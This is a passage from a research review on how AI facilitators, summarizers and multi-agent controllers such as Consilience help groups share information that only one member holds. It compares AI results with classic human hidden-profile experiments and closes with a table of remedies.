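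Better information explains little of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues counted the members of each group who could tell that A was best from their own facts and the chat. At least two members could do so in 18 groups without a facilitator, 13 with private messages and 23 with public messages. If the groups with public messages had used their information only as well as the unassisted groups did, about 36% would have succeeded. The extra information therefore accounts for about 3 of the 24 percentage points of improvement with public messages, and none of the improvement with private messages. These estimates are rough because some categories contain only a few groups.

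Helping a group agree is still useful. Most of the additional agreements were on the right candidate, and a committee that can't agree may have to postpone its decision. But helping a group agree is different from getting a member to share information that only they hold, such as the landlord's offer that only the accountant knows about.

### Why the results differ

The combined effect in the hiring experiment was probably between 7 and 41 percentage points, a range that doesn't overlap with the one for GPT-4o in the city experiment. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the different results. The experiments differed in at least nine other ways.

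| | City experiment | Hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| First preferences | All members lean to the same decoy | Each member leans to a different candidate, one of them the right one |
| Knowing that information differs | A reminder to some groups | A test before the task |
| Rule for the best option | None given | Most exceptional ratings |
| Payment | Flat fee | Bonus for a unanimous right choice |
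| Timing of AI messages | Every 90 seconds | When a score exceeds 70 |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Measure of success | Majority choice | Unanimous vote |

Any of these, or a combination of them, could explain the difference. All are still hypotheses, though some are more plausible than others.

**First preferences** are a strong possible explanation. One member of each hiring group had facts that pointed to A, so the task was not strictly a hidden profile. That member could argue for A from the start, and the disagreement gave everyone a reason to compare facts. In the city experiment, all five members could agree on Myloria at once. Disagreement alone may not be enough, since it didn't help in the 1985 experiment when researchers split groups between two wrong candidates.

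The scoring rule is another difference between the experiments. Once the ratings were in the chat, members only had to count them, and the facilitator's summaries listed the number of exceptional ratings for each candidate. In the city experiment, members had to decide how much nightlife mattered compared with traffic, which left more room for their initial preferences to influence the choice.

**The measure of success** could also explain much of the difference. Nearly all the city groups were unanimous anyway, so a facilitator that mainly produced agreement could not have improved their results.

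**Group size** may matter because a facilitator has more people to draw out in a group of five, and each has less time to speak. In the city experiment, three of the five members held all of Eldoron's unique good points.

Payment probably matters less. Two thirds of the hiring groups without a facilitator failed, even though they could earn the same bonus. The bonus might still have made people more willing to follow the facilitator's suggestions. It also required a unanimous vote, so it rewarded agreement as well as accuracy.

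Knowing that group members have different information is probably not enough by itself. The city groups that got the reminder chose Eldoron only 21% of the time.

The experiments can't separate the effects of the facilitator's timing, its devil's advocate messages and the model it used. Some city participants complained that GPT-4o was repetitive or made them feel rushed, which supports the timing hypothesis. The evidence that the devil's advocate messages mattered is weaker, because the public and private versions had the same success rate even though 76% of members received such a message in the public version and only 56% did with private assistants.

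The most informative next experiment would run both tasks with no facilitator, with the 90-second facilitator and with the scoring facilitator, using the same model for both facilitators. If the scoring facilitator worked on both tasks, its design would be the likely reason. If both facilitators worked only on the hiring task, the likely reason would be the task itself. Detecting a 24-point difference between the tasks would take roughly 125 groups in each of the six combinations.

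Researchers could then change one feature at a time, such as redistributing the same candidate ratings so that all members start with the same wrong favourite, withholding the scoring rule, or turning off the devil's advocate. They should also report both majority and unanimous votes and add a full-information condition, which neither experiment had. Without one, it is unclear how well the groups would have done if every member had started with all the facts.

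### AI devil's advocates

Earlier experiments had tested the devil's advocate on its own. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also received a prediction from a separate AI model, which was often wrong. A devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 argued against either this prediction or the group's majority. It either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout.

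Of the four versions, only the one that kept challenging the AI prediction significantly improved accuracy. Its effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.047), so it could easily be a chance result among four comparisons. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. All members saw the same information about each defendant, so the experiment doesn't show whether a devil's advocate can draw out facts that only one member knows.

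The groups that made the most accurate decisions also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They put 905 people into three-person chat groups, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI members. People recognized the AIs only 31% of the time.

In one task, participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a plane crash in the cold, first alone and then alone again after a discussion. Those who had talked with another person and one argumentative AI improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups. The argumentative AI brought no such benefit in the ethical or creative tasks. Across the tasks, it made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion. A supportive AI improved discussion quality but not individual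 performance.

A group might therefore reject a facilitator that helps it, or keep one that is pleasant but unhelpful. However, the argumentative AI was a hidden teammate, and people may react differently to an assistant whose job is to raise objections.

### Passing on a junior member's views

Some people keep quiet because they are afraid to disagree with a superior. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies in 24 groups, each with one "junior" and three "seniors". The seniors believed they could award the junior a bonus. The researchers gave the two roles different goals, so the junior usually preferred a bolder option.

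In half of the groups, GPT-4o raised its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. Each group also made one decision without AI. The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI passes on objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
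| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the AI pass on juniors' objections backfired. Some seniors ignored the objections because they came from an AI, and the juniors then watched the group dismiss their ideas. Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, but both declines were statistically significant. The AI seems to have had little influence on the outcome whatever it did, since the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior also felt less alone with an AI devil's advocate, but another doubted it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

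These groups disagreed about goals and had no hidden right answer, so the results concern minority views rather than facts that only one member knows. Hiding the source of such a fact could do even more harm. If the AI presented the landlord's offer as its own point, the other members wouldn't know to ask the accountant whether the offer was in writing.

### When to speak

An AI facilitator that decides when to speak can still pick a bad moment. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, collected 35 group chats about research or travel plans. The participants then wrote 384 messages containing facts that would have helped, and marked where in the chat they would have wanted each one. The researchers asked 15 models to choose when to send the same messages.

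| | Matched a participant's ideal moment |
|---|---|
| Models that could see the whole chat | 57.8% |
| Models that could see five messages ahead | 22.4% |
| Models deciding live | 19.0% |
| People from outside the group deciding live | 23.7% |

When models decided in real time when to speak, 46% of their messages came before any participant would have wanted them, and only 1% came too late. Their written reasoning shows why they spoke too early. In 93% of cases, their only stated reason for speaking was that the message was relevant to the current topic, and they almost never considered waiting.

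Wang and colleagues tested factual messages, and timing may matter less for a nudge than for those. In a group with a hidden profile, it may also be better for a facilitator to speak too early than too late, because members tend to stop looking for information once they agree. But people may learn to ignore a facilitator that interrupts too often.

### Assistants that have the facts

Some assistants can supply a missing fact themselves. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that joins a video meeting, listens to the conversation and compares it with a document it received beforehand. If someone misstates a fact, or the group needs one that the document contains, Jarvis first waits for someone else to supply it. If nobody does, it speaks or raises a virtual hand, and can show the relevant page on screen.

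In live meetings with 23 people, 163 of Jarvis's 164 contributions were at least partly correct. Together, Jarvis and the participants corrected 74% of the errors the researchers had planted and filled 83% of the gaps in the group's information. Of the 23 participants, 21 preferred to see the source on screen.

An assistant with access to relevant documents could correct a member's mistake about information nobody else in the group holds, which facilitators like GPT-4o can't do. If the accountant misremembers the landlord's offer, nobody else on the committee can correct it, but an assistant with a copy of the landlord's letter could. The assistant is limited to what is in its documents, so if the landlord made the offer by telephone, the accountant still has to mention it.

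### Over-reliance and quick agreement

Chiang and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which groups followed an AI's recommendations more readily than individuals did, including when the AI was wrong. Alsobay and colleagues kept their facilitator from recommending a city so that groups would feel the decision was their own. They warn that an AI offering its own judgment could bias groups or make them too dependent on it.

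A facilitator can influence the choice even if it recommends nothing. The devil's advocate in the hiring experiment argued for a rival candidate without knowing which candidate was best. Summaries carry a less obvious risk because, like meeting notes, they can leave out facts that only one member holds. If the accountant mentions the landlord's offer and the next summary omits it, members who rely on the summary may forget it. Neither experiment reports how often this happened. Alsobay and colleagues have published all their transcripts and the facilitator's messages, so researchers could measure the retention gap directly.

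Córdova and colleagues also warn that groups with AI help may agree too easily, or get so used to the help that they become worse at organizing their own discussions. Their experiment was too short to test the second concern, but it gives slight support to the first. Their odds ratios imply that about 17% of groups without a facilitator agreed on a wrong candidate, compared with 25% of groups with one. The difference could be due to chance, but a group that agrees on the wrong option may be less likely to reconsider than one that is still divided.

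## Which remedies from research on human groups work for AI

Psychologists have tested many methods of getting groups to use what only one member knows. The AI facilitators in the city and hiring experiments combined several of these methods, so we can't tell from those experiments which ones matter.

A remedy should help an AI system only if the system has the problem that the remedy solves. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people mention more unique facts if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting. An AI agent with its files open doesn't need help recalling them. According to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), changing the size of a human group or making it answer to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of facts nor the decision.

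Professional training doesn't seem to be enough either. PsyBlog describes a 1998 study by Larson and colleagues in which each physician in a group of three watched a slightly different video of the same patient. The groups spent more time discussing shared facts than unique ones, and groups that failed to pool the unique facts made less accurate diagnoses.

### Telling everyone who knows what

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve, with some of the critical clues missing from each member's version. When the researchers told the whole group who had extra information about each suspect, groups mentioned more unique clues and named the right suspect more often. Telling members individually that they would get extra information about a suspect had no such benefit, so the improvement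 came from members knowing what to expect from each other.

Brodbeck and colleagues suggest two reasons. Members with a known field concentrate on it, and there they have something new to say. The others can also trust a fact they can't confirm, because it comes from the person who ought to know. But specialists often talk about things outside their field, and then they mostly bring up facts everyone already has.

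Naming one expert helps only with what that expert knows. *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion* (Franz and Larson, 2002) compared groups with an identified expert, an unidentified expert or no expert. Experts contributed more information, especially when the group knew who they were, but the other members did not contribute more. If the clinic committee introduces the accountant as the person who talked to Mill Road's landlord, the offer of a lift will probably come up, but the surveyor may still not mention that Mill Road could open three months sooner.

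AI agents often don't know what information the others have. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 did better when Li and colleagues gave it even a general warning that agents' facts might differ. A list of which agent has read which files would be more specific. This remedy is easy to try because whoever divided the files can add the list to every prompt.

The National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) reports that giving members separate roles as decision makers and advisers may also increase their focus on unique information. Many AI systems already separate these roles, with a lead agent that makes decisions based on its subagents' reports. The lead agent still has to ask open questions, since coordinators in TeamGym that asked narrow ones missed facts.

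### Saying that there is a right answer

Stasser and Stewart changed only what groups believed about their task in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992). Students read a murder mystery and met to discuss it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they didn't. When each critical clue was held by only one member, the groups that believed they had enough evidence focused more on the critical clues, and 67% of them found the culprit, compared with 35% of the other groups.

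Brodbeck and colleagues argue that groups asked for a judgment tend to negotiate between opinions, while groups asked to solve a problem look for evidence. But believing that a correct answer exists isn't enough. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) told every group that one option was clearly the best and that members had some unique information, but groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option found the best one only 7% of the time.

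AI agents also agree too early, so it might help to give them the same framing, that the evidence contains an answer nobody has found yet. Li and colleagues found that instructing agents to cooperate or to reason step by step had no effect, but neither instruction included that claim. For many real decisions, the claim would be untrue. A clinic committee choosing a building, for example, can honestly say only that the combined facts may favour a different building from the one its members prefer.

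### Exchanging facts before preferences

Most groups start by asking what everyone thinks. Jarrett (2010), in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, quotes the psychologist Andreas Mojzisch, who puts the figure at 90%. Of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues analysed closely, 14 began with the group asking each member for their choice.

*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) tested how much this habit harms decisions. In three experiments, people worked alone and received all the information that the other "members" of an invented group had. Some also read invented preferences for those members. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 61% of those who saw no preferences solved the hidden profile, compared with 28% of those who saw them. The preferences did harm even when one invented member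 favoured the right option.

A fourth experiment used 60 real groups of three. Of the groups that exchanged facts first, 40% succeeded, compared with 7% of those that exchanged preferences first. If the two conditions were equal in size, 12 groups succeeded in the first and two in the second.

People who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts. The researchers ruled out two other explanations: that people were defending their own position, and that they had too much to read. The remedy therefore improves people's use of the facts as well as the discussion.

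A language model processes the whole transcript, but early votes could still influence how it uses the rest. The evidence from AI is encouraging but uneven. Imel and colleagues' instruction to state observations before making recommendations helped Llama but not Qwen, and hiding probabilities helped AI forecasters on only one of two sets of questions.

A meeting summarizer can't change the order in which people spoke, but a program could remove votes and recommendations from the transcript, have a model summarize the remaining facts, and then add the members' preferences in a separate section.

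### Real and assigned disagreement

Splitting groups between two wrong candidates did not help in the 1985 experiment, but the split was unreliable because Stasser and Titus gave students different facts and hoped their preferences would differ. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked students for their preferences and formed groups based on the answers.

The students acted as an airline's hiring committee choosing among four pilots. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student had read only some of these points. In each student's version, the best pilot had three good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and two bad.

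| Preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All members prefer the same wrong pilot | 7% of 28 |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 26% of 46 |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 62% of 42 |
| Every member has all the facts | 100% of 19 |

Groups whose members disagreed mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 54% in groups whose members agreed. They also repeated facts more than twice as often and talked for 26 minutes instead of 15. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members compared preferences, found that they matched and ended the discussion.

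The study gives strong evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is already right, but weaker evidence that they benefit from disagreement when everyone is wrong, because the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular combinations of preferences.

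Assigning people to disagree is easier to arrange but less reliable. Greitemeyer and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for a different candidate. These groups discussed more facts, both shared and unique, than groups that talked freely, and they mentioned more unique facts with practice, but their decisions were no better. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon in which a devil's advocate improved decisions but increased personal friction.

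Assigned criticism can also lead a group to abandon a good decision. Nicholson and colleagues asked 56 groups to choose a university president. Each group then imagined that its choice had turned out badly after a year, listed possible reasons and decided again. Of the 25 groups that had first chosen wrongly, 44% switched to the best candidate, but 58% of the 31 groups that had chosen correctly switched to a worse one. The number of correct groups therefore fell from 31 to 24.

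This first study had no control group, and its task was easy enough that more than half of the groups were right at the start. Nicholson and colleagues ran a second study with a control group and conclude that the exercise helps overall. However, the exercise involves criticizing whatever answer the group has chosen, even when that answer is right.

Assigned dissent has the same weakness in AI agents. It doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy in HiddenBench but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's by about two thirds. Real disagreement is hard to create in a hidden profile because the shared facts lead nearly every agent to the decoy. When agents do disagree, a system should keep the disagreement in the record, for example by passing on each agent's answer and reasons instead of only the majority's.

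### Repeating facts and writing them down

A group's leader can keep a fact that only one member holds in the discussion by repeating it. The evidence for this is indirect. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek, which found that a switch from a worse decision to a better one was more likely when shared facts were not repeated. Leaders are also well placed to do this because, according to PsyBlog, people with higher status are more willing to share what only they know.

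A written record helps only if the writer includes everything, and people's records favor shared facts just as their discussions do. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites a 1995 study by Stewart and Stasser in which groups' written summaries were more likely to include facts that everyone had known than facts that only one member had known.

*Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested complete records with individuals. People who listed and organized all the information about each option were more likely to identify the best and worst options. Sorting the facts into good and bad, or into new and familiar, made no further difference. This suggests that marking a fact as new doesn't by itself make readers use it properly.

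Specific steps seem to work better than general intentions. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer in which all groups committed to reviewing the advantages of the options they didn't prefer. Groups that also made an "if-then" plan to do so before the final decision performed better. In a 1996 study by Hollingshead, making groups rank all the options also improved discussion and decisions.

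AI agents show a similar pattern. In HiddenBench, a procedure that told GPT-4.1 agents what to contribute in each round helped them far more than telling them to share everything. The AI secretary's summaries also helped. A running record is therefore one of the better-supported remedies for AI, as long as agents state their facts.

### Consilience, a controller for AI discussions

Babu and colleagues combined several of these remedies in Consilience, the controller that raised average accuracy on HiddenBench from 28.5% to 84.3%. The agents report their probabilities for each option only to the controller, so it can track their preferences without revealing them to the other agents.

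The controller then calculates a score for the state of the discussion:

J = a₁H + a₂D + a₃R − a₄G + a₅C + a₆P

The weights a₁ to a₆ are fixed in advance, and a lower score is better.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| H | How undecided the group is on average |
| D | How much the agents' probabilities differ |
| R | How much the last message repeated earlier ones |
| G | How much new, relevant evidence the last message added |
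| C | The length of the discussion, in thousands of words |
| P | Early agreement on weak evidence |

P is designed to detect the typical failure in a hidden profile. It applies only if, early in the discussion, the group gives one option more than a 70% chance and the last message added little evidence (G below 0.3). P then equals the leading option's probability times (1 − G). If AI agents playing the clinic committee gave Park Street an 85% chance early on, after a message with G = 0.1, P would be 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

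The simplest version of the controller uses fixed rules to choose one of four requests. The last column shows how much removing each request lowered accuracy, averaged over versions of the controller.

| Request | When the controller makes it | Who answers | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the leading option | Confidence is high but recent evidence is weak | The agent who disagrees most | 1.2 points |
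| Explain your disagreement | Agents disagree strongly | The agent who disagrees most | None |
| Give one new fact | The discussion is repetitive or uninformative | The agent who has spoken least | 3.8 points |
| Give concise evidence for or against an option | In all other cases | The agent who has spoken least | 4.6 points |

Most of the loss from removing requests for facts came from a version that can end the discussion at any time. That version lost 13.8 points without the last request in the table, presumably because it stopped before quiet agents had stated their facts.

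### What the controller's guarantee covers

Consilience can also check a request before using it. It tries all four requests on copies of the discussion and compares the resulting scores, where lower is better. The "regret" of a request is its score minus the lowest score. If the four scores are 0.20, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.40, and the controller proposed the request that scored 0.25, the regret is 0.05.

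The system uses practice discussions to set a limit on acceptable regret. With 19 practice discussions and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the limit is the 18th smallest regret (0.9 × 20 = 18). In a new discussion of the same kind, the controller's proposal will stay within the limit at least 90% of the time. If a proposal exceeds the limit, the system uses the request with the least regret instead.

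This guarantee applies only to J, and Babu and colleagues acknowledge that a request with a good score may not make the right answer more likely. The check also requires many model calls. With four agents, each trial needs one message and four new sets of probabilities, so the four trials take at least 20 calls per round. On the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged 83.0% with the check and 82.4% without it, so the check seems to add little accuracy.

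### Why Consilience works so well

Some of the improvement probably comes from the agents' prompts. Unlike the standard HiddenBench prompts, the Consilience prompts list the facts "visible only to you" separately from the shared ones and ask agents to share relevant evidence. Running ordinary discussions with the Consilience prompts would show how much the controller contributes.

Consilience's exact choices seem to matter less than its overall procedure. When the researchers picked requests at random from those that passed the check, Qwen3-8B agents still succeeded 82.75% of the time with two versions of the controller, compared with 14.9% in ordinary discussion. Choosing the speaker by Consilience's rule was also only slightly better than taking turns.

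Groups under the rule-based controller did better than the 73.1% average of single agents with all the facts. Small models benefited most. Qwen3-4B scored 37% as a single agent with all the facts and 83% in a group under the controller, while Qwen2.5-32B scored about 90% either way. The groups worked through the evidence one message at a time, while the single agents had to answer without discussion, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning steps that a single agent could also use.

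The improvement was smaller on a second set of tasks, in which agents planned a trip and each knew a different traveller's preferences. The best version of the controller averaged 66.8%, versus 49.8% for ordinary discussion.

Using different models in the same group brought no clear benefit. Babu and colleagues put four models together and rotated which one received which facts. The mixed groups averaged 91.4% under the rule-based controller, and groups of copies of one of those models averaged 93.5%.

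The GPT-4o facilitator in the city experiment made similar requests without improving people's decisions. Drawing out facts should help AI agents more than it helps people with a firm initial preference, because the agents usually reach the right answer once they have all the facts.

### Measures for a summarizer that has every contribution

None of these requests helps a program that summarizes a finished meeting or a closed consultation. It already has everything people said, so it needs ways to avoid losing facts while it writes.

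One remedy is to have the program extract every distinct claim and merge duplicates before it chooses what to include and starts writing. Padmakumar and colleagues tested a similar method, with a separate selection step, on news articles and found that it improved coverage.

After writing a draft, the program can **check each contribution against the draft** for claims it left out. For the accountant's remarks, it would check whether the notes mention that the landlord will pay for a lift. Cunningham and colleagues made a related comparison for every speaker in the European Parliament debates, but they used it to measure omissions, not to repair them.

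**One remedy is a separate list of points that come from a single source.** The Department for Transport's tool does something close to this with its "golden insights". Listing these points in an appendix takes less space than adding them all to the summary.

**Review by contributors** can help because the accountant may notice an omitted fact that nobody else would miss. The Habermas Machine's rounds of criticism are an encouraging precedent, although they have been shown to help only with minority opinions.

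The three-stage formula, with the same invented numbers for a unique fact as before, shows how much these measures could achieve.

| Change | Stated | Kept | Used | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| A check restores 80% of the omitted facts | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Requests bring out more facts | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

With these invented figures, asking for facts during the meeting helps more than checking the notes afterwards. Once a consultation has closed, only checking the notes is possible.

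### Whether rare points deserve special treatment

The main objection is that many rare points are rare because they are wrong, trivial or made up. Imel and colleagues' results support this objection, since keeping the rarest facts did serious harm when those facts favoured the decoy.

A rule that favours rare points is also easy to exploit. A lobbyist for Park Street could get a false claim about Mill Road's foundations into the notes just by being the only person to make it. A rule that favours common points can be exploited too, because the lobbyist could submit the same claim under 50 names.

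The best reply is that a program can list rare points for checking without giving them extra weight. The list would show the landlord's offer with the accountant's name, and somebody would ask to see the offer in writing. The committee would treat it as unconfirmed until they had seen it. They would also check the claim about the foundations, and a survey would show that it was false.

Naming who holds a fact helps the person who checks it but can mislead a model that makes the decision, as holder tags did in CrossProfile. A system should therefore show the names only to the checker. Once somebody has confirmed a fact, the deciding model can receive it without a count of how many people mentioned it.

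Checking points that appear in only one reply takes time. If 5,000 replies contain 300 such points and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 50 hours. Someone could also flood the list of points with invented claims. Limiting how many points each contributor can add and asking for a source would reduce both problems.

To shorten the list, the checker should test whether the unconfirmed points could change the decision together. Testing them one at a time fails in a hidden profile. On the shared facts alone, Park Street leads Mill Road by three to one. Adding any one of the three unique facts makes it three to two, adding two makes it a tie, and only adding all three puts Mill Road ahead. A filter that tested each fact separately would therefore reject all three.

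### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Stage | Result with people | Result with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone who knows what | Stated, used | More unique clues and more right answers | A general warning raised GPT-4.1 from 23% to 37% | Use it, since it costs little |
| Say that there is a right answer | Stated | 67% against 35% | Not among HiddenBench's instructions | Try it when it is true |
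| Exchange facts before preferences | Stated, used | 40% against 7% | 31 points for Llama, no detectable change for Qwen | Use it |
| Real disagreement | Stated | 26% against 7%, or 62% if one member is right | Mixing models brought no clear gain | Preserve it where it exists |
| Assigned disagreement | Stated | More facts, mixed effects on decisions | Doubled one model's accuracy and cut another's by two thirds | Test it on each model first |
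| Ask quiet members for facts | Stated | More facts but no better decisions in the city experiment | Part of Consilience, which went from 28.5% to 84.3% | Use it for AI agents |
| Repeat facts or keep a running record | Kept, used | Complete lists improved individual decisions | The secretary raised accuracy from 4% to 24% and from 17% to 71% | Use it, but get the facts stated first |
| List claims before writing | Kept | Complete lists improved individual decisions | 7 to 13 points more coverage with a separate selection step | Use it |
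| Check each contribution against the draft | Kept | – | Researchers have used a similar comparison to measure omissions | Promising, needs a test on unique facts |
| List single-source points separately | Kept | Sorting facts by novelty made no difference | 90% recall, probably overstated | Use it for checking, not for extra weight |
| Let contributors review the draft | Kept | – | Minority opinions gained influence | Use it, especially in small groups |
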